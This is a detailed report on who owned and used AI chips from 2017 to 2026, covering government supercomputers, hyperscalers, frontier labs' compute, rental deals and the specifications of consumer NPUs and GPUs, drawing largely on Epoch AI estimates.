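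Two cruder methods produce higher figures. The first uses the growth in the total computing power of public machines, which was 1.8-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, according to *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). Had this continued, the 170,000 would have become about 450,000 by November 2026. The second uses the TOP500's combined Linpack score of 19.57 exaflops. If every machine on the list had El Capitan's ratio of AI computing power to Linpack score, the total would be about 480,000 H100e. The figure for governments should be lower, because some of these machines belong to companies and many have no AI chips. But Blackwell chips have a higher ratio than El Capitan's, and some public machines are not on the list.

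Governments and public universities therefore likely owned between 150,000 and 500,000 H100e in late 2026, probably nearer the low end. That is 1% to 3% of the more than 15 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates are installed worldwide. The range excludes secret machines, state-owned companies such as HUMAIN, and anything that governments rent.

It is sometimes unclear whether a government owns or rents a machine. Lockwood thinks that Equinox will be an Oracle "dedicated region", a section of Oracle's cloud installed in the customer's building, and that Lux is one already. The cloud company normally owns the hardware in such arrangements. If this is true of Lux, Oracle owns the newest machine at Oak Ridge, even though it stands in a government laboratory and serves government scientists. Excluding Lux would lower the estimate of 240,000 by up to 19,000.

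### Which countries host the chips

A government can have some power over chips on its territory even if it does not own them. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the United States hosted about 75% of AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025 and China about 15%. China's share had seemed to reach 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether that was real or a result of missing data.

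The Chinese machines in the dataset had about a fifth of the computing power of the American ones when measured at 16 bits, but about an eighth when measured in H100e (110,000 against 850,000), presumably because more of China's chips run no faster with 8-bit numbers. Machines in the European Union had 50,000 H100e. Since the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world total, the true figures would be five to ten times higher.

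Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, examined the part of this capacity that anyone can rent. Cloud companies divide their data centers into regions, and customers choose the region where their work will run. In October 2023, the researchers used the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies to record which Nvidia chips each region offered.

Researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had GPUs, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Only nine regions had the H100, then the most powerful chip. Eight of them were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. China's regions mostly offered the V100, a chip from 2017.

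The researchers sorted countries into three groups. Those in the "Compute North" host chips suitable for training advanced models. Those in the "Compute South" have older chips, better suited to running existing models. Most countries are "Compute Deserts", with no public cloud AI chips.

US export controls explain why China has older chips, but not why countries that were free to buy new ones also have older chips. New chips may reach American data centers first. Early demand in the United States may also have led cloud companies to build there and then expand those sites because that was cheaper than opening new ones.

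The census counts a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands, and it ignores TPUs and other custom chips. The researchers interviewed ten experts, none of whom would or could give numbers of GPUs per region. But the experts generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, so a full count would probably show greater concentration.

### Why hosting is not control

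In a later paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguish three levels of control: whether the chips are on a country's territory, which country the data center's owner is from, and which country the chip's maker is from. They studied nine cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market. According to The Decoder, American companies ran 87 of the cloud regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

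Few countries do well on all three. IT Pro's *So much for data sovereignty* counts 33 countries that have the regions, but nearly all of them rely on Nvidia chips. A government that hosts an American company's data center can tax it, inspect it or cut off its power, but the American government can give orders to the company that runs it.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* measured how common this situation is across 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing power. The measure is rough because some of the money pays for land, buildings and ordinary servers. If the figure is even approximately right, the US government could influence about half of foreign data center capacity through the American companies that operate it. Orders to an operator can affect chips that have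 been running abroad for years, whereas export controls work mainly before a chip is sold.

Some governments now try to reduce this dependence through their choice of supplier. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty, with different requirements for European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press. American companies have responded with "sovereign" products. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI (2026), reviewed those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they can give a country more say over its data and infrastructure, but often change how it depends on American suppliers without ending that dependence.

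### Control without ownership: the US orders of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off access to AI models without owning them or the chips they run on. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1, so people whose personal agents ran on either model lost access to it for 19 days.

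An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but developers have a strong reason to volunteer because the government had just shown that it could take a model off the market. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

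This power differs from the control that comes with owning or renting chips. The Department of Energy can decide what El Capitan computes, and an agency that rents chips can decide what they compute within the terms of its contract. The order to Anthropic stopped the company from offering two models but gave the government no chips to use. A government with 1% to 3% of the world's AI compute can therefore still decide which models everyone else may run in data centers under its jurisdiction. It would find it harder to withdraw an open-weight model that people had already downloaded to their own devices.

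## 2022 to 2026: who owns AI chips, and which labs use them

Companies own nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the chips they used.

Buyers rarely publish how many chips they have, so Epoch's researchers use the sellers' accounts to estimate how many chips each maker sold. They then divide those chips among the buyers and run simulations to estimate how far off the result might be.

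### How many chips the makers have sold

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a different method for each chip maker. For Nvidia, the estimate starts with the data-center division's revenue. Computing hardware brings in 80% to 85% of that revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and the rest comes from the cables and switches that connect the chips. The researchers subtract the networking revenue, along with a small amount from software and cloud services, and divide what is left by the average price of each chip model.

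Epoch AI estimated, for example, that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at about $43,000 each, for a total of $23 billion. Each B300 is equal to about 2.5 H100s, so the sales came to 1.37 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google designed them for its own use. The researchers estimate their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and assumptions about its profit margin. They rely on company statements for Amazon's chips, and on analysts and press reports for Huawei's. They are most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon.

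Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows how large errors in these estimates can be. In January 2026, Epoch raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% after concluding that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had thought. In March, it replaced an inference about Amazon's Trainium2 with Amazon's own figures, and the estimate fell from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The difference is roughly 700,000 H100e, more than xAI's fleet at the time.

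By the end of 2025 the makers had sold about 20 million H100e in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. That average includes the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

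According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

The world total tripled in 2025, so chipmakers sold about 13 million of the 20 million H100e that year. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total reached roughly 42 million by the end of September 2026 and will be roughly 53 million at the end of December. Governments' 150,000 to 500,000 H100e would then be 0.4% to 1.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of September. The previous section's range of 1% to 3% is too high for late 2026 because it uses the total of more than 15 million from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which came out at the start of the year.

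### How Epoch divides the chips among buyers

Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about two thirds of the total, so the division of its chips matters most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for ownership describes four steps:

1. Start with what Nvidia discloses about its largest customers. For most of 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-center revenue. The researchers take this to mean Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.
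2. Divide that revenue using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centers supplied about 88% of that revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought no gaming cards, so its share of the data-center part was a little over 21%.
3. Compare the result with each buyer's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's budget during a rapid AI buildout. The researchers thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%.
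4. Correct for discounts. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less per chip than other buyers, so the same money gets them more chips.

The discount correction depends on hyperscalers' share of the market, *h*, and the discount they get, *d*. Each of their dollars buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. If they make up half the market and get a 10% discount, that is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 6% more chips.

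The analysts' estimates affect the results much more than the discount does, and they are getting old. Most date from 2024 or January 2025, but Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The researchers therefore had to carry older shares forward to estimate who owns the largest part of the world's stock. The shares must add up to what Nvidia discloses each quarter, which somewhat reduces the risk of a large error. A mistake about one company's share would mostly assign chips to the wrong hyperscaler.

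The researchers use different methods for other owners. They assign all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. They estimate xAI's share from the capacity of its two data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. They split AMD's chips using a single firm's estimate for 2024, which gave Meta about half and Microsoft 30%.

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, publishes the electrical capacity of its data centers, which was 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. The researchers used this figure to calculate that the company had about 852,000 H100e, including chips still waiting for power. As a check, they estimated that the running chips would have brought in $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, compared with CoreWeave's reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

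The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as a chip's price or Microsoft's share, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The published estimate is the median result, and the interval covers the middle 90% of results. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain. This is because some errors affect both companies. For example, if Nvidia sold fewer chips than the researchers think, all its customers have fewer.

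### The five largest owners and everyone else

The table breaks down the 20 million H100e. Most of the figures come directly from Epoch's pages. Those for "Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle" and "All others" are calculated by subtraction.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 6.9 million | 35% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
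| Companies based in China | 1.0 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| All others | 3.4 million | 17% |

Google leads because of its TPUs, which make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. The other hyperscalers got most of their computing power from Nvidia.

The hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, the latest figure. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data for it was not yet final.

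When the ownership data was new, Epoch AI's newsletter gave the five companies a lower share, "about two-thirds", probably because of an error in the data. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, the researchers had forgotten to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The correction on April 15 removed about 1 million H100e from "Other" and from the world total. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e are 71% of the corrected total of 20 million but 68% of the earlier 21 million, which fits the newsletter's wording.

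The five companies are far ahead because they spend so much. Epoch AI estimates 2025 capital expenditures at about $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, with Oracle at about $35 billion in the four quarters through November. Amazon spent more than any of them, but a large minority of its budget goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

The five companies' share may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to them, and their share of its data-center revenue fell to slightly over 50%. The researchers had estimated over 55% for the previous quarters of 2025.

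Dozens of neoclouds probably own most of the Nvidia chips in the "All others" row. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Sales that Nvidia classes as "sovereign AI" made up 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025. These are mostly for projects that governments promote but companies own, in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore, so they don't belong in the governments' total in the previous section.

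China-based companies owned less computing power than any of the four largest hyperscalers, and over half of theirs came from Huawei chips. The breakdown by location is somewhat different. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### Smuggled, unsold and idle chips

The figure for China leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China this way in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips bought officially since 2022. The world total already includes the smuggled chips because Nvidia sold them to other buyers first, often server makers or small cloud companies in Asia. Counting them under China would raise its share from 5% to between 7% and 13%.

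The total excludes Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. But it includes chips that are too old to be in use, because the researchers do not subtract retired chips. They consider the effect small, since most of the world's AI chips are less than two years old.

The delay before chips start running has a larger effect. Nvidia often sells to a server manufacturer, which has to assemble the machines and ship them before installation can begin. If the average delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. A separate count, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), avoids this problem by listing Nvidia chips as deployed, installing or announced. Epoch AI also has a site-by-site inventory of data centers,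 but in September 2026 it covered only an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and the same will be true of Hyperion, a data center Meta is building. Epoch's researchers want to know who controls the chips, so they assign such sites to the technology company. The figures would therefore be a misleading measure of the companies' assets.

### How much the labs use

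In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American labs could use at the end of 2025, whoever owned it:

| Lab | H100e, median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's capacity |
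| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Capacity of the Colossus data centers |

SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The current version of the model gives it a slightly higher figure, 635,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that Chinese labs are missing because the researchers know the American industry better.

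The estimate for Google DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100e and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI then uses two percentages that did not come from Google. It assumes that DeepMind's models took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which gives 1.58 million H100e.

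The estimate for Meta assumes that its AI lab gets about half of the company's AI computing power, and that most of the rest runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Part of the evidence for this is passing remarks by analysts on a podcast.

Anthropic's figure comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic's reported bill for cloud computing in 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which cost less than Nvidia's. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e, which also gives some support to the estimate of over a million.

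### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the labs to have published its total capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting these figures into a number of chips requires knowing how much power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and other computing equipment.

By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts in all, so a gigawatt can run about 690,000 of them. A newer Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the computing power, so a gigawatt of Blackwell chips provides about 1.2 million H100e. The researchers assume that OpenAI's new chips each year were the same mix that Nvidia had sold about one quarter earlier. A simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

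| End of year | Capacity | Added that year | Mix of new chips | H100e added | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | – | A100s and H100s | – | 0.10 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.4 GW | Nearly all H100-class | 0.28 million | 0.38 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.3 GW | Two thirds Blackwell, by power | 1.35 million | 1.73 million |

The full model gives almost the same result, 1.74 million. OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years, and its computing power grew faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

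The conversion could be too high. If OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling and other building systems, the company had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The researchers give this a 10% chance, partly because another method supports the higher figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time. The two methods agree less well for 2024, giving estimates of 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

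In 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute, close to 900,000 H100e, for research and training, and the other half to serve around a billion users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, and less went to the final training of models it released.

### Who rents from whom

The labs rent their chips through interlinked contracts, and several of the companies involved compete with each other. Most of the terms below come from Epoch AI. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* is the source for the 2027 agreement between Google and Anthropic.

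| Provider | Customer | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, $1.25 billion a month, agreed in May 2026 |
| SpaceX | Google | 110,000 GPUs, $920 million a month from October 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | About 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 |
| Google | Meta | $10 billion over six years |
| CoreWeave | Meta | $14.2 billion through 2031 |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | $22 billion in contracts signed in 2025 |

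SpaceX owns a lab that competes with Anthropic and Google, yet it rents chips to both. After handing over Colossus 1, it had about 1.1 million of its 1.4 million H100e left for its own lab in mid-2026. Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, is paying SpaceX about $11.50 per chip-hour, assuming the GPUs run around the clock. In August 2025, a comparable Blackwell chip rented for about $3.30 an hour on a long contract. Google's price may include other services, but the large difference suggests that chips were very scarce.

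Some labs are starting to buy chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to receive about 600,000 of them in 2026. Those would provide 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Investment firms are paying for much of the expansion, which will make it harder to say who owns the chips. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom is working with Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

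### Why the five labs used less than half

The medians for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, assuming chips took one quarter to install.

If installation took two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the labs' 6.1 million would be 51%. But a longer delay also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were available to their labs. The model's low-end values for the share of those chips in operation reduce the labs' total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The labs' share was therefore probably under half, though only slightly under if installation was slow. Epoch AI notes that the chips cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers might add as much as 5 percentage points.

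No one has published a full breakdown of the rest. Meta and Google use a lot of it for recommendation systems, many of which now have the same basic design as language models. By the medians above, Meta was running about 800,000 H100e that were not for its lab, and Google about 1.8 million, including chips it rents out. Other users include smaller AI developers, Chinese companies, people who run open-weight models in the cloud, and researchers who train models for biology, robotics or video.

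### Could OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the world's compute?

Epoch AI estimated in a May 2026 essay that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year while the world's total tripled. If both labs grew at OpenAI's pace from a combined share of 20%, and the world's total kept tripling, their share would increase by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five.

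The essay presents this as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the difference between the two growth rates. The table shows how long the labs would take to go from 20% to 80% under other assumptions.

| Labs' growth per year | World's growth per year | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 7.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | Never |

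Evidence from 2026 suggests that the world's total AI computing power is growing somewhat less than threefold. The largest American technology companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up about 75% from roughly $400 billion in 2025, according to Chatly's *NVIDIA Reports $81.6 Billion in Q1 Revenue, Beats Estimates*. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate the money would buy about 2.3 times as much new computing power as in 2025.

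Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended in April 2026 also suggest slower growth. Its data-center revenue was $75.2 billion. If 82% of that was for computing hardware, and buyers paid the B300's price of about $43,000 per chip, Nvidia sold about 3.6 million H100e, roughly twice what it sold in the same months of 2025. It expected total revenue to rise another 12% in the following quarter. The slower growth may be temporary, because Google's TPU shipments have grown much faster and Nvidia has since begun shipping its next generation, Rubin. Together, these figures suggest that the world's total will be about 2.4 to 2.7 times as large at the end of 2026 as a year earlier.

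Growth in the labs' computing power is harder to estimate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. With chips 30% more cost-effective, this would buy four times the computing power. But rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis that found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply. If OpenAI had to pay 30% more for all its compute, the same budget would buy only about 2.4 times as much as in 2025. Long contracts at older prices probably protect it from most of the increase, so roughly three- to fourfold growth is plausible.

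Anthropic is expanding faster. It reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone, nearly as much as in all of 2025. The assumption that the two labs grow faster than the industry is therefore well supported for this year, and the gap between their growth rate and the industry's may be larger than in the essay's example.

The two labs would find it much harder to keep quadrupling their computing power every year through 2028. They had 3.3 gigawatts of electrical capacity between them at the end of 2025. Even with more efficient chips, they would have to increase that capacity 2.5- to 3-fold each year, reaching between 50 and 90 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The Broadcom arrangement would supply a little over 20 gigawatts, and OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" range.

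The labs could keep growing faster than the industry for a while by renting chips now used for other work. Once they used most of the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as the total. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and took up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. To maintain fourfold growth, companies would need to more than double their spending every year, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

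## 2017 to 2026: AI hardware in phones and PCs

Consumers buy AI chips too, usually inside a phone or PC they want for other reasons. The neural processing unit (NPU) in such a device is worth a few dollars to a few tens of dollars, according to the consulting firm Deloitte, while a leading data-center chip costs $30,000 or more. NPUs have become much faster since they first appeared in phones in 2017. Memory has improved far more slowly, and in 2026 orders from data centers made it scarce and expensive.

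### What an NPU does

The first two phone NPUs were announced ten days apart. Huawei (2017) presented its Kirin 970 chip in Berlin on September 2, 2017, and Apple announced the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, with the A11 chip, on September 12. Apple (2017) rated the A11's "neural engine" at 600 billion operations per second, or 0.6 TOPS. AnandTech's *Huawei Shows Unannounced Kirin 970 at IFA 2017* (2017) reports a rating of 1.92 TOPS on 16-bit numbers for Huawei's NPU, about three times what the graphics processor in Huawei's previous phone chip could do. Apple gave no precision for its figure, so the two ratings may not be comparable.

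An AI model stores its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices, and running it mostly means multiplying these matrices by the numbers that represent the input. An NPU is a block of circuits that does many of the multiplications and additions this requires at once, usually on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. It saves energy by keeping intermediate results close to the circuits that need them.

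AppleInsider's *Inside iPhone 8* explained that Apple could have sent AI tasks to the GPU, but that circuits designed for matrix multiplication do them better. A GPU is more flexible because it also has to handle the many other calculations that games require, and it uses more power as a result. That flexibility helps developers when a new kind of AI model needs an operation that the NPU's designers did not foresee.

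The difference has shrunk as GPUs have gained their own matrix circuits. Nvidia has put them in gaming cards since 2018, and Apple added them to the iPhone's GPU in 2025. A PC with a gaming card therefore has most of its AI computing power in the card, even if its main processor also has an NPU.

### Specifications since 2016

The table gives peak ratings for dense 8-bit arithmetic where the maker publishes them or they can be calculated from its other figures. Prices are US prices at launch. Apple does not publish the memory or bandwidth of iPhones, so those figures come from the type of memory chip inside. A dash means there is no official figure or no retail price.

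| Device | Year | TOPS | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phones** | | | | | | |
| iPhone X (Apple A11) | 2017 | 0.6 | 3 | 34 | – | $999 |
| iPhone 12 Pro (A14) | 2020 | 11 | 6 | 34 | – | $999 |
| iPhone 15 Pro (A17 Pro) | 2023 | 35 | 8 | 51 | – | $999 |
| iPhone 17 Pro (A19 Pro) | 2025 | – | 12 | 77 | – | $1,099 |
| **Laptops** | | | | | | |
| MacBook Air (Apple M1) | 2020 | 11 | 8 | 68 | – | $999 |
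| Surface Laptop (Qualcomm Snapdragon X Plus) | 2024 | 45 | 16 | 135 | – | $999 |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H, chip only | 2026 | 50 | up to 96 | 154 | 25 | – |
| **Gaming graphics cards** | | | | | | |
| Nvidia GTX 1060 | 2016 | 17 | 6 | 192 | 120 | $249 |
| Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | 45 | 11 | 484 | 250 | $699 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 2020 | 284 | 24 | 936 | 350 | $1,499 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 2022 | 661 | 24 | 1,008 | 450 | $1,599 |
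| Nvidia RTX 5070 | 2025 | 247 | 12 | 672 | 250 | $549 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | 2025 | 389 | 16 | 640 | 304 | $599 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 2025 | 838 | 32 | 1,792 | 575 | $1,999 |
| **Desktop AI machines** | | | | | | |
| Mac Studio (Apple M1 Max) | 2022 | 11 | 64 | 400 | 115 | $2,399 |
| Mac Studio (Apple M4 Max) | 2025 | 38 | 128 | 546 | 145 | $3,499 |
| Framework Desktop (AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395) | 2025 | 50 | 128 | 256 | 120 | $1,999 |
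| Nvidia DGX Spark | 2025 | 250 | 128 | 273 | 240 | $3,999 |

For phones, laptops, the Macs and the AMD desktop, the TOPS figure covers only the NPU, and the GPU in the same chip adds more computing power. The power figures are only roughly comparable, because some are for a chip and others for a whole computer.

NPUs in laptops are still getting faster. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite, which reached laptops in 2026, has an 80 TOPS NPU, almost twice as fast as its predecessor's. Gaming cards have gone longer than usual without getting faster. Judd (2026) notes in *Steam Hardware Survey* that Nvidia has apparently cancelled an update of its RTX 50 series, and mentions talk of a delay to the next series. Nvidia's best gaming cards in December 2026 were therefore still those from early 2025.

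### Arithmetic has grown faster than memory

In every type of device, arithmetic speed has increased the most:

| Comparison | Years apart | TOPS | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone X to iPhone 15 Pro | 6 | 58× | 2.7× | 1.5× |
| GTX 1080 Ti to RTX 5090 | 8 | 19× | 2.9× | 3.7× |
| GTX 1060 to RTX 5070 | 9 | 14× | 2× | 3.5× |
| Mac Studio, M1 Max to M4 Max | 3 | 3.5× | 2× | 1.4× |

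The iPhone's 58-fold increase is probably overstated, because Apple likely began rating its phone chips on 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in 2023. The phone chips' rating jumped from 17 TOPS in 2022 to 35 in 2023, yet the M3 chip for Macs, released a few weeks after the 35-TOPS phone chip, was rated at only 18. Without the change in rating method, the increase would be about 29-fold, still far more than the gains in memory and bandwidth.

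Most of this extra arithmetic speed doesn't speed up text generation. The iPhone 15 Pro can read about 51 billion 8-bit parameters a second from memory, so generating text for a single user requires only about 0.1 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of the NPU's 35 TOPS. The same calculation gives 11% for the iPhone X, so even the first neural engine could do arithmetic faster than memory could supply the parameters. The faster NPUs are more useful for processing long prompts, recognizing speech and editing photos.

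Gaming cards have gained more bandwidth than phones, but a dollar buys hardly any more memory on them than it did in 2017. The GTX 1080 Ti cost about $64 per gigabyte and the RTX 5090 costs $62, without adjusting for inflation. Among cheaper cards, the price per gigabyte rose slightly, from $42 for the GTX 1060 to $46 for the RTX 5070. By contrast, a dollar spent on a top card bought over six times as much 8-bit arithmetic in 2025 as in 2017.

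Better models have done more than better chips to make personal devices useful for AI. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) divided the accuracy of models small enough for personal hardware by the power the chip used. Between 2023 and 2025, better models raised this ratio 3.1-fold and better hardware raised it 1.7-fold, for a combined gain of 5.3-fold. Data-center chips were still at least 1.4 times as efficient as personal hardware when both ran the same model one request at a time. Data centers normally serve many requests at once, which would increase their advantage.

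### Why some PCs can hold models that no gaming card can

A gaming card has its own memory, soldered onto the card next to the GPU. This memory is fast but expensive, and no gaming card in the table has more than 32 GB. If a model is too large for the card, the part that doesn't fit has to stay in the PC's main memory and reach the GPU over a connection that carries about 64 GB a second. The RTX 5090 reads its own memory 28 times as fast, so a model slightly too large for the card can run far more slowly than one that fits.

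In a PC with unified memory, the main processor, GPU and NPU all share the same memory. On a machine with 128 GB, the GPU can run a model that takes up most of that memory, without copying data to and from a separate memory of its own. These machines use the kind of memory found in phones and laptops, which is slower than a gaming card's but cheaper per gigabyte. The Framework Desktop's launch price, for the whole computer, was about $16 per gigabyte of memory.

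Saad-Falcon and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 60 GB. They fit in the 128 GB of memory in an M4 Max but need almost twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Apple also launched a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory in 2025 for $9,499.

The disadvantage is speed. The Framework Desktop needs half a second to read all 128 GB of its memory, so a model that filled it and used every parameter for every token would produce only two tokens a second. Models like gpt-oss-120b avoid this by using only a small part of their parameters for each token. They suit unified memory well because they need a lot of memory but much less bandwidth than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

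### Phones in use

Few people own the machines in the table. Most phones and PCs in use are several years old, and many were cheap when new.

Phone makers have shipped between 1.1 and 1.3 billion smartphones a year since 2022. Assuming a phone lasts four or five years, including time with second owners, there are about 5 to 6 billion smartphones, with an average age of two to two and a half years. Some of these are spares, so the number that people use every day is probably closer to 5 billion.

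Perhaps half of the phones in use have some kind of NPU, because all iPhones since 2017 have one, as do most new Android phones in the middle and upper price ranges. Far fewer have a fast one. Apple shipped about 500 million iPhones in 2025 and 2026 combined, judging by figures from the market research firm IDC, and most of them had an NPU rated at 35 TOPS or a newer one. If older iPhones and Android flagships add another 300 million, about 15% of the phones in use are in this class. The 300 million is a guess, and the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

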